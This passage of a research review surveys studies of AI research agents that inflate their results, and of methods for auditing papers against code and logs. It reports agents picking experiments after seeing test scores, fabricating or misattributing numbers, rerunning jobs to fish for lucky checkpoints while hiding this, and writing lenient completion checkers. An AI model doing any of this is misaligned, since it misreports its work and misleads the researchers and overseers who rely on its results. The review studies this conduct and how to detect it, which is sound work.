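Each system ran ten times for each combination of noise type and metric order in the prompt. When the prompt listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the flattering one. It chose this metric while planning, before it had any results. When the prompt listed colour-weighted accuracy first, it reported both metrics in 17 runs and only shape-weighted accuracy in three. Those three were all among the ten runs where shape-weighted accuracy was the flattering metric, but the difference from none in the other ten could easily be chance.

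The AI Scientist reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs and only the less flattering metric in two runs. In the other 16 it reported neither, and instead used measures such as the F1 score, the training loss or a metric of its own. So neither system clearly chose metrics to flatter its method. But the baseline results were in the two specified metrics, so a reader cannot compare them with a training loss.

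### Selection after seeing the test results

The clearest bias appeared when the systems selected which experiments to build on or report. Standard practice is to make that choice using validation data and to use the test set only once, at the end. In both systems, the test scores were available during selection.

Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects from each system and picked five experiments from each project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then made a second version with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. They ran the selection step ten times per project on each version. If the selection step relied on validation performance, as it should, its choices would be the same in both versions.

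| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

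With the scores reversed, the AI Scientist chose the experiment with the worst validation performance about half the time, which it had never done with the original scores. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. The 200 trials in each column come from only 20 projects, so they are not fully independent, but the shift is much too large for that to matter.

The model was asked to find the best of several experiments and could see the test scores, so it may have treated them as the most relevant numbers. The result therefore doesn't show that it knowingly broke a rule. The developers could remove much of the problem by hiding the test scores until the choice is final.

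The experiment also does not measure how much the practice inflates a published result. In ordinary runs, validation and test scores mostly agree. With a test set of 10,000 examples, choosing the highest test score from five models that are all 80 per cent accurate would add about half a percentage point at most, though the increase is larger on small test sets.

### Do newer models still do this?

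Nobody seems to have repeated these four tests with newer models. The closest follow-ups are two studies from November 2026, both of which used data with nothing to find.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on its 2,000 participants. Agents could choose the outcome, the subgroup and the exact analysis, and the prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong at most 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54 per cent of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna on 98 per cent.

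To test whether the results affected the choice of analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues re-ran GPT-6-Luna on random subsamples of each dataset. The agent picked its original analysis again in 10.1 per cent of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as significant as before, and in only 0.3 per cent of the other subsamples. Like the experiment with reversed test scores, this one changed the results while keeping the task the same.

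Models differ in how selectively they report results. When asked for the most statistically compelling result from real data on minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout. An agent's statements about its own caution are a poor guide to its behaviour. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

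The agents given these prompts were asked for a finding, so they were partly following instructions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026), the instructions allowed agents to conclude that there was nothing to report. The task was also closer to a baseline comparison, because each agent built a model to forecast monthly investment returns and judged whether it would beat a forecast based on the average of past returns. On 110 series with no predictable pattern, Claude Opus 5.5 expected its model to beat the average in 34 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16 per cent, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44 per cent and the much smaller Qwen3-32B in 35 per cent. A conventional statistical test gave a false positive in 8 per cent.

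Liu then told the three commercial agents to claim a win only if the evidence passed a 5 per cent significance test that took account of everything they had tried. False claims fell to between 0 and 3 per cent, but the agents also missed more real patterns. Detection of the strongest patterns fell from 74 to 45 per cent for Opus and from 59 to 6 per cent for Sol.

Current models still tend to report gains that aren't there when they set their own standard of evidence, though one sentence can change this a great deal. The tendency is not universal, since the two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up their marketable claims. It is not known whether current systems still pick benchmarks by their position on a list.

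### What logs and code reveal

Most of these flaws are hard to see in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues measured how hard by assembling 200 research projects for each flaw, half with the flaw and half without, and using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to classify each project as flawed or not. The model was given only the paper at first, and then the paper with the logs and code. Random guessing would be right half the time.

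| Flaw | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Flawed projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

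The model did little better than guessing when it had only the paper to detect flaws from. Luo and colleagues say that the logs and the code each improved detection, but they report results only for the two together. The systems had produced few or no cases of leakage and metric misuse on their own, so the experimenters planted some by hand. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The experimenters also told the model in the prompts which flaw to look for.

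Even with access to logs and code, the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound projects on average. If one paper in ten had a particular flaw, more than three quarters of the model's flags for that flaw would be wrong. The flags could help an editor decide which papers to check, but they are wrong too often to justify rejecting a paper.

A stronger model with better-organized records does much better. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, took 50 claims from a run of their research agent and altered half of them to inflate the results. GPT-5.6-Sol looked for the altered claims. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of flagged claims that were false, was 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so without the record the model must have missed most of the false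 claims. The developers were testing their own system, and the errors were artificial.

Records also help less when the evidence is scattered. Three auditing runs on a different coding agent's logs all missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The relevant facts were in the logs, but spread over several experiments.

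*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 117 agent-written papers. AI reviewers with access to the code and logs scored the papers 0.4 to 0.9 points lower on a ten-point scale than a tool that read only the manuscripts did. Some of that difference may be because the AI reviewers were stricter than the tool.

Having the code may not be enough for human reviewers to find errors in a paper. Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an agent's paper. The four who had the paper and code reported 21 problems, and one matched a planted error. The other four also had the full research record and an AI assistant that could search it, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched planted errors.

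## Audits that check papers against their code and logs

With language models as judges, evaluators can audit the integrity of dozens or hundreds of papers. The most quoted early figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which built 201 research tasks from the topics of machine-learning workshops but tested the experimental stage on only ten, using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment the agent described. Later papers cite this as "80 per cent", but with ten tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

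In the logs, when the code crashed or a software library was missing, the agent filled the gap with some simulated results, even when it had been instructed not to fabricate. Chen and colleagues suspect that it prioritizes output that looks complete over output that is correct.

Human reviewers caught some of these cases by common sense. One noticed that a paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored close to 0.5. The automated judges, which also had the code and logs, caught more.

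*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) examined only manuscripts. Six research systems produced 45 manuscripts from the questions behind eight award-winning conference papers. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 that met a minimum length. Three people then reviewed each accepted manuscript, and 59 per cent of their reviews flagged fabricated or unsupported claims.

CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, writes text but runs no experiments, so any experimental result it presents as its own is invented. Yet only 33 per cent of the human reviews of its papers flagged fabricated or unsupported claims, the lowest rate among the four systems whose papers reached human review. That rate is based on at most three papers, so the exact figure means little, but experienced reviewers missed inventions that checking the empty experiment folder would have exposed.

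### Fifteen problems set by scientists

The largest audit so far is *Into the Unknown*, from October 2026. Its developers asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. In about half of them, the goal is something other than a better score, such as finding how much hardware noise an algorithm can tolerate.

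The scientists also said what a successful follow-up would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into a task description and a rubric of specific grading questions, and the scientists then made 112 corrections. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the task description, which stated every condition in the rubric. They had internet access and no time limit. For six of the problems they had a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, and the developers restarted each agent up to five times so that it could check and improve its work. Undisclosed grading conditions and limits on time or computing power therefore explain little of the agents' failures.

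The rubric covers integrity, completeness and whether the work meets the scientist's own standard. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times with access to all the files. A submission had to pass every item, and an item passed if at least three of the four judgments agreed on it.

None of the 135 submissions passed the whole rubric, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one was both honest and complete.

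A paper fails the integrity check if it fails any single item, so the integrity figure makes the typical paper look worse than it is. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the benchmark's published files and counted 2,376 integrity items, about 18 per submission. An agent that passed each item 95 per cent of the time, independently, would fail the check on about 60 per cent of its papers. Some of the recorded failures are small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another reported ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

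But most of the failures involved more than a single slip. When the developers required only 90 per cent of the items, the number of passes rose from 21 to 31, all from the same three agents. None of the 90 submissions from the other six agents passed even then.

### The rows on comparisons

The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions had each kind of integrity failure. A submission can count in several columns.

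| Agent | Failed on integrity | Paper and code did not match | Numbers contradicted the evidence | Claimed work that was not done | Misreported baseline results | Misleading comparisons or conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
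| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 114 | 90 | 85 | 68 | 15 | 21 |

Flaws in comparisons were much rarer than mismatches between paper and code. Between 22 and 36 submissions had at least one of the two comparison flaws, depending on how many had both. The three models at the bottom of the table, all open-weight, account for 12 of the 15 misreported baselines.

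The counts may be low partly because many of the problems do not require a comparison with a baseline. The re-analysis by Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounts for this by counting only the items that the judge applied. Comparison flaws were still fairly rare in this judge's assessment. Items about honest reporting of baselines failed 8 per cent of the time and items about selective reporting 5 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for items on whether the paper matched the code and 38 per cent for items on whether numbers could be traced to their source.

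Some unfair comparisons may be counted in the other columns, though. One paper described an "identical schedule" across experimental conditions whose schedules differ in the records. If one of those conditions was the baseline, the comparison was unfair, but the judge would have recorded it as a mismatch between paper and code.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had no failures in either comparison column. With 15 submissions per agent, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18 per cent. Pooling all 45 submissions lowers that limit to about 6 per cent, if they are treated as independent. These three agents also produced 5 of the 23 submissions that used held-out test data during development, which can inflate a margin even when the baseline is reported correctly.

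These newer models did better than most of the others, but this may be partly because the agents ran in different software. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the completion check, which determines whether to restart an agent, broke down much more often for some of the Claude-based agents than for others.

Longer runs had worse integrity scores, with a median of 2.3 hours for submissions that passed and 9.2 hours for those that failed. The link disappears once Alfaqeeh and colleagues control for the agent and the problem, because the slower agents were also the less reliable ones. The difference in run times is therefore not good evidence that a long search gives an agent more opportunity to pick flattering results or lose track of its records.

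### How the runs went wrong

*Into the Unknown* reviewed the records of 64 runs to find out why the submissions fell short. In 58, it found lenient self-checking, where an agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, the agent noticed a shortfall and reported it instead of trying to fix it. In 21, the agent replaced the required work, without permission, with fewer experiments, a narrower goal or an easier comparison.

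All six runs without lenient self-checking were by GPT-5.6 Sol. The list of inspected runs includes none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it gives no evidence of why those two did comparatively well.

In one example of a lenient check, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a method at two settings each, but its launch script included only one setting. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from that script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

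Claude Opus 4.8 was similarly lenient in a comparison. Its task was to find a better way of choosing the next measurement in an automated experiment, and the new method had to beat two existing ones, SMART and gSMART. On one of the five test functions, the agent's own script labelled the result a regression. The agent accepted the result because the new method was no worse than SMART, the weaker of the two existing methods, although gSMART and evenly spaced measurements both did better. In its notes, the agent called this "an honest non-win".

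In another run, the same model had to improve a quantum algorithm so that the computation it needed grew more slowly as the required accuracy increased. The new version's measured growth rate was 2.08, worse than the baseline's 1.56. The agent then compared the two versions at equal error and found that its own needed about half to three quarters as many calls to the main routine. It decided to rebuild the paper around this reduction.

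The saving may well be real, but the agent chose this comparison after the planned one failed. It also ran the two versions at mostly different settings, although the task asked for the same ones. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied similarly narrowed a claim until they could defend it. If a paper accurately describes a comparison chosen this way, an audit of its numbers will find nothing wrong.

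### Misattributed numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers in a sample of submissions were misattributed rather than invented, although commentators often describe failures like the 85 submissions with contradicted numbers as fabrication. The team took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for each one in the agent's files. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, and 158 were traceable to the result that the paper described. Of the remaining 53, annotators found 47 in the files, but attached to a different experiment, metric or run, and could not find the other six. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers, the team found that misattribution made up 81 per cent of the unsupported ones.

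Several of the examples bear directly on comparisons:

- One paper gave its proposed method a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992. That was the baseline's score.
- An error of 0.144, reported for a control that used raw inputs, came from a different arm of the experiment that used a learned encoder.
- A paper presented the result of a single seed as the average over three.
- In another, a supposed error of 0.045 was the standard deviation of a different run.

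The labels look reliable. Two annotators from the research team independently labelled the same 48 numbers and agreed on 45, after the first annotator revised four labels to fit the written rules. Each revision matched the label the second annotator had already chosen.

The conclusion that most of the numbers were real is less certain, because result files contain so many values that an invented number will often match one by coincidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers, 87 per cent of the altered values still matched some entry. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented and matched at the same rate, about 46 would have appeared somewhere in the files, close to the 47 that the annotators found.

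Altered values stay close to real results, where the files contain the most numbers, so a number invented from nothing might match less often. The baseline's score appearing under the new method's name is also unlikely to be pure coincidence. But some matches clearly were coincidences. One paper reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many operations, and the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step had taken. The annotators counted this as a wrong source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say there were only "a few cases" like this but don't give a number. Four in five is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of misattribution than as an estimate.

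Some of the six missing numbers were quoted from earlier literature, so not all of them were fabricated. The agents may have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

These results differ sharply from those in MLR-Bench, partly because the 2026 agents could usually get their experiments to run. The two studies also measure different things. If an agent's code simulates a result and saves it to a file, a paper that copies the number correctly passes as traceable, though other items in the rubric should catch some of these cases. The judge found hard-coded results in only two submissions, which suggests that crude fabrication has become uncommon in this setting. It also found 68 submissions that claimed work nobody had done, which is fabrication even if every number in the paper is real.

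### Tracing a number to the run behind it

Misattributed numbers pass the most obvious automatic test, which searches the files for the reported value. On the labelled sample, this test accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests whether the value belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model and searches only machine-written result files, ignoring the agent's code, notes and prose.

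In the first step, the value match, the checker collects every entry in the files that rounds to the reported number at the reported precision. For example, an entry of 0.87487 matches a reported 0.8749. If nothing matches, the checker labels the number untraced.

The second step is the context score. The checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching entry, such as its label and file name:

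context score = (words in both) / (√(words in either) × √(words around the number in the paper))

Suppose the sentence in the paper has nine relevant words, the entry has four, and they share three. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9) ≈ 0.32. With only one shared word, the score would be about 0.10, below the 0.12 that the checker requires from the best-matching entry.

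The third step is the decoy test, which guards against coincidence. The checker replaces the reported number with ten nearby values and repeats the first two steps for each. For a reported 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than all ten decoys.

One paper reported that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one's label, "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave it a context score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just under the threshold. The checker left the number unattributed, and the human annotators also concluded that it came from the wrong source.

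#### Few false certificates, many missed numbers

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92 per cent (plausible range 84 to 97 per cent). Most of this precision comes from the context score. The decoy test adds no precision on the labelled numbers, but it cuts the share of deliberately altered values that the checker would certify from 18.9 to 1.3 per cent.

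A certificate is good evidence for a number, but the checker has low recall. It certifies only a little over a third of the traceable numbers. It often misses one because the sentence reports several results at once, which dilutes the overlap in words. In the two labelled samples, 57 and 72 per cent of the numbers it did not certify were traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of misconduct.

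Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognized more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, about 95 per cent, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Among numbers not used to tune the checker, both methods accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions, leaving out mainly those with very large files. It certified 76 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 per cent for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 per cent, although the benchmark's judge had rated it nearly as highly as Sol. This may be because the judge looked at only two or three questions about traceable numbers per submission. Opus 5.5 may report its main results correctly but make mistakes in the rest.

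The comparison between agents is less reliable than it looks, because part of the gap probably comes from how they label their result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, since the checker's recall was about the same for Sol as for the other agents in the labelled sample. But the checker finds only a little over a third of traceable numbers on average, and it certified three quarters of all the numbers in Astra's papers. Even if every one of those numbers is traceable, its recall must be well above average there, perhaps because Astra labels its result files in words that it also uses in the paper. Labelling may also explain Opus 5.5's low score. The figure for Astra also rests on only four submissions with 113 numbers.

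### How much depends on the judge

*Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra as its judge, which was also the best-performing agent. To test whether another judge would agree, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. Opus passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. They disagreed on eight submissions, seven of which Opus passed and GPT-6 Astra failed. The sample deliberately included many of the submissions that had passed, so neither figure gives a pass rate for the whole benchmark.

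Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's cleanest, then Anthropic's, then the open-weight models. This is evidence against the idea that Astra's success came from marking its own work. Compared with Astra, Opus was most lenient with Anthropic's agents, failing them on 8.1 per cent of items to Astra's 16.7 per cent. That could be favouritism, but the difference between the groups is small enough to be chance.

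Some of the disagreement may be noise. Opus graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. In a separate test by the benchmark's developers, it gave the same integrity verdict in all four attempts for only 69 per cent of submissions, compared with 87 per cent for Astra. When a submission must pass every item, one changed answer can reverse the verdict. The two judges also ran in different software and had different access to files.

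Nobody has settled which judge was right about the submissions they disagreed on. The benchmark's developers compared Astra's verdicts with the opinions of the original scientists, each of whom reviewed three of the agents' papers without knowing which agent had written them. Astra's verdicts agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. But the scientists reviewed the papers as scientific work and did not compare them with the logs, so their reviews provide little evidence about whether the integrity verdicts were correct.

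Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues compared their own agent with the second version of the AI Scientist on ten tasks, using two models as judges. On a ten-point scale, Gemini gave the AI Scientist 5.0 and Chen's agent 2.2. Claude, which had also run the experiments for Chen's agent, gave the AI Scientist 3.5 and Chen's agent 5.7. The published averages, 4.25 for the AI Scientist and 3.95 for Chen's agent, make the systems look almost equal, although the judges differed by 1.5 points on the first and 3.5 on the second.

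The count of 114 failures in *Into the Unknown* is more trustworthy as an order of magnitude than as an exact number. A more lenient judge might have passed many more submissions, but most of the evidence for the worst cases does not depend on fine judgment. For example, a judge only has to check whether the four missing runs are in the logs.

### A faithful report of a weak baseline

An audit can show that a paper accurately describes what the agent did, but not that the agent's methods were sound. In the earlier example, an agent tries 20 worthless variants, reports the best, and compares it with a baseline that scores one point too low because it was poorly tuned. Both scores are in the logs under the right names, so the checker would certify them, even though the expected margin of 1.93 points reflects no real improvement.

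If an agent runs an experiment 20 times and reports only the best result, an auditor can find the other 19 runs in the logs. A poorly tuned baseline is harder to detect, because skipped tuning leaves no entry there. An auditor can recognize it only by knowing what the baseline should have scored.

The problems in *Into the Unknown* often supply that knowledge, because they build on published work. Outside the integrity check, the rubric has items on whether the agent reproduced the original paper's baseline as the task required. At least 69 submissions fell short on these items, including eight by Claude Opus 5.5, eight by GPT-5.6 Sol and five by GPT-6 Astra, the three agents with no failures in either comparison column. Some of these may be documentation failures rather than low scores, but they show that a baseline can be reported honestly and still be inadequate.

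One case involved a model that predicts the energies of molecules. Claude Opus 4.8 had to reproduce the published version before building on it, and its copy missed the required accuracy. The agent wrote in the paper that it had not fully trained the model, called the gap "disclosed under-convergence", and argued that its conclusions did not depend on closing it. A reader knows that the baseline is weak, and roughly by how much, because they can compare it with the published accuracy. If the agent had chosen its own task and baseline, as research agents usually do, neither it nor an auditor would have had a published figure to measure the shortfall against.

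## Experiments in which the true improvement is known

A few studies measured the agent's true improvement, which auditors usually don't know, independently of the agent's own account. They compared the improvement with a known innovation, retrained the new method or tested it on data the agent never saw. The results show how much of the claimed gain was real, and some also show whether the rest came from a weak baseline, selection or luck.

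### Rediscovering a published method

InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI, gives agents a problem that a recent human paper has solved, without showing them the paper. The agents have to invent a post-training technique that beats a strong existing baseline. Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a language model after its initial training on text. The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports how Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did with 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access.

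Both agents reported inflated results. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that part seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to.

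When the agents stopped making progress, they inflated their scores by repeatedly running nearly identical training jobs, some of which scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them. The transcripts show that both agents knew the reruns would falsely raise their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

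According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who summarize the study, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates a score more than choosing one best run does. Suppose an agent trains the same useless method ten times and tests each run on four datasets. Scores on each dataset vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so taking the best run for each dataset raises the average score by 1.54 points. If the agent must submit one run for all four datasets, good and bad luck partly cancel out within each run, and the best run's average score is only about 0.77 points too high.

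Newer models that had probably read about SDPO during training did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned the method, although it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore also had trouble implementing a known idea, and an agent with this problem will also have trouble building a strong baseline.

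These are early results from one problem. SDPO is also a high standard for comparison, because it is a published success and many human projects with the same budget would have produced nothing comparable. The 15 per cent is therefore little evidence of how the agents compare with a typical researcher. The high standard does not weaken the finding that the agents inflated their results.

### Keeping the luckiest run

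Agents do not always rerun an experiment until they get a lucky score. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 119 existing runs, 91 of them from PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model for a particular test. A language model judged whether the agents had broken the rules, for instance by choosing a random seed according to its score. On the five tasks where any agent broke them, GPT-5.6 averaged 0.3 violations per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.1. In three of these two models' four violations, the agent reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best score.

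GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 broke the rules more often, 1.6 and 0.8 times per run respectively. They almost always did so in a different way, by looking at which test questions the model had failed, writing training examples to cover them, and testing again.

The judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs that PostTrainBench's auditors had ruled were cheating. But those auditors looked for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models, so their agreement is weak evidence that the judge detects reruns well. InnovationEval's agents may also have had more reason to fish for good results, since they had a lot of computing time left and no working idea.

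Selection can happen without any intent to mislead. Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models*, used agents to redesign parts of a neural network that solves a wave equation. The score was the error in conserving two physical quantities that should stay constant in the solution. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the system evaluated 50 designs and trained each one only once, because a run took tens of minutes. The researchers later retrained the original network and the winning design ten times each.

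| | Error in the reported run | Average error over ten retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.215 | 0.165 |
| Winning design | 0.00066 | 0.00160 |
| Reduction in error | 325-fold | 103-fold |

The reported improvement was about three times too large, for two reasons. The winning design's average error was 2.4 times the error in its winning run, and the original network had an unlucky run, with an error 1.3 times its average. In two other series of experiments, which used different language models, the same original network was trained once per series and had errors of 0.128 and 0.185. Compared with the error of 0.128, the same winning run would have been a 194-fold improvement.

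A second design, which the researchers had picked by another measure, averaged 0.00142 on retraining, slightly better than the supposed best design, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either one. The improvement over the original network is still very large, and Moloshnikov and colleagues give both the selected and the average figures in their abstract. But a typical margin in machine learning is a few percentage points, and the same kind of selection can account for the whole margin.

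### Mistaking noise for progress

An agent can also be misled by its own results long before it writes the paper. Shi and colleagues looked at what agents concluded after each experiment in two settings where the benchmark had logged the actual result. The settings were the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and Chip-Bench, where agents improve a hardware design that a hidden grader scores. An experiment counted as a true improvement if it beat the best result so far in the same run.

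| The agent's reading of the result | Truly improved, speedrun | Truly improved, chip design | Later built on, speedrun | Later built on, chip design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, an experiment the agents called an improvement was far more likely to be one than an experiment they dismissed. But five out of six claimed improvements did not set a new best, and the agents built on nearly all of them. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 extended a false improvement. Shi and colleagues explain that rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most changes to the configuration did.

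On chip design, results the agents called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than results they did not comment on, possibly because the agents did not see the hidden grader's scores. The agents were also no more likely to build on a result they had called an improvement than on one they had called a failure, so the 52 per cent is not evidence that they were pursuing false successes.

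The standard in this table is strict. An agent may call a result an improvement because it beats the starting point or the version it modified, which can be true even if an earlier experiment did better. Some of the 84 per cent on the speedrun may therefore be true under a different comparison, though that would still be a poor reason to build on them.

In chip design, repeated attempts at the same idea added little after the third. The fourth and later attempts made up 36 per cent of experiments but contributed 10 per cent of the real gain. They beat the previous best about as often as the first three did, but by much less.

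#### How many runs it takes

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examine the same problem in a related field, where programs automatically improve AI agents rather than write papers. These programs propose changes to an agent's prompts, stored memories or supporting software, test each change, and keep whatever scores higher. Zeng and colleagues argue that the proposals are often good enough but the tests are too noisy to identify the good ones. Their experiments consisted of 1,030 independent improvement runs and more than 2 million test attempts.

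In one experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, choosing between two candidates by a single test run picked the better one 49.7 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Language models that judged the candidates did no better.

Zeng and colleagues had a program write 100 sets of instructions and tested each one 16 times on ten new tasks. The estimated success rate was 49.2 per cent for an average set and 61.8 per cent for the best-scoring set on each task. Most of this rise came from picking the highest score and would have appeared even if all 100 sets had been equally good. Real differences between the sets added a little over 3 points.

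A researcher can calculate how many runs a comparison needs:

runs per method = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / margin)² × (variance between runs + variance between tests)

The first variance measures how much the finished product's quality varies when the whole improvement process is rerun from scratch. The second measures how much one finished product's score varies from test to test. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference.

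Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results from nine papers and found that the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. If the two variances combine to give a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the top of the typical range they measured, detecting a 3.4-point margin requires 2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 23 runs per method. Only six of the 171 results were averaged over more than one run, and none included a variance estimate. People wrote these papers, so a research agent that reports a three-point gain from a single run is following normal practice in the field.

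The number of runs needed to detect a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, so a gain half as large needs four times as many runs. An agent that tests 20 ideas once each will often learn less than one that tests two ideas ten times each, but it is much more likely to get an impressive result.

### Gains that held up on new data

Other experiments found that agents produce real improvements. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called Agent4Sci from 20 published benchmarks in fields such as chemistry, ecology and astronomy. People first checked that the best published model could be reproduced, and that model became the baseline. Four agents then had 12 hours and eight GPUs each to improve on it. The agents never had access to the final test data, and a separate agent ran the finished models on it.

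At least one of the four agents beat the baseline on each of the 20 benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that any of them made a real improvement. If none had, and each had an even chance of scoring slightly above the baseline on each benchmark, the same result would have occurred more than a quarter of the time.

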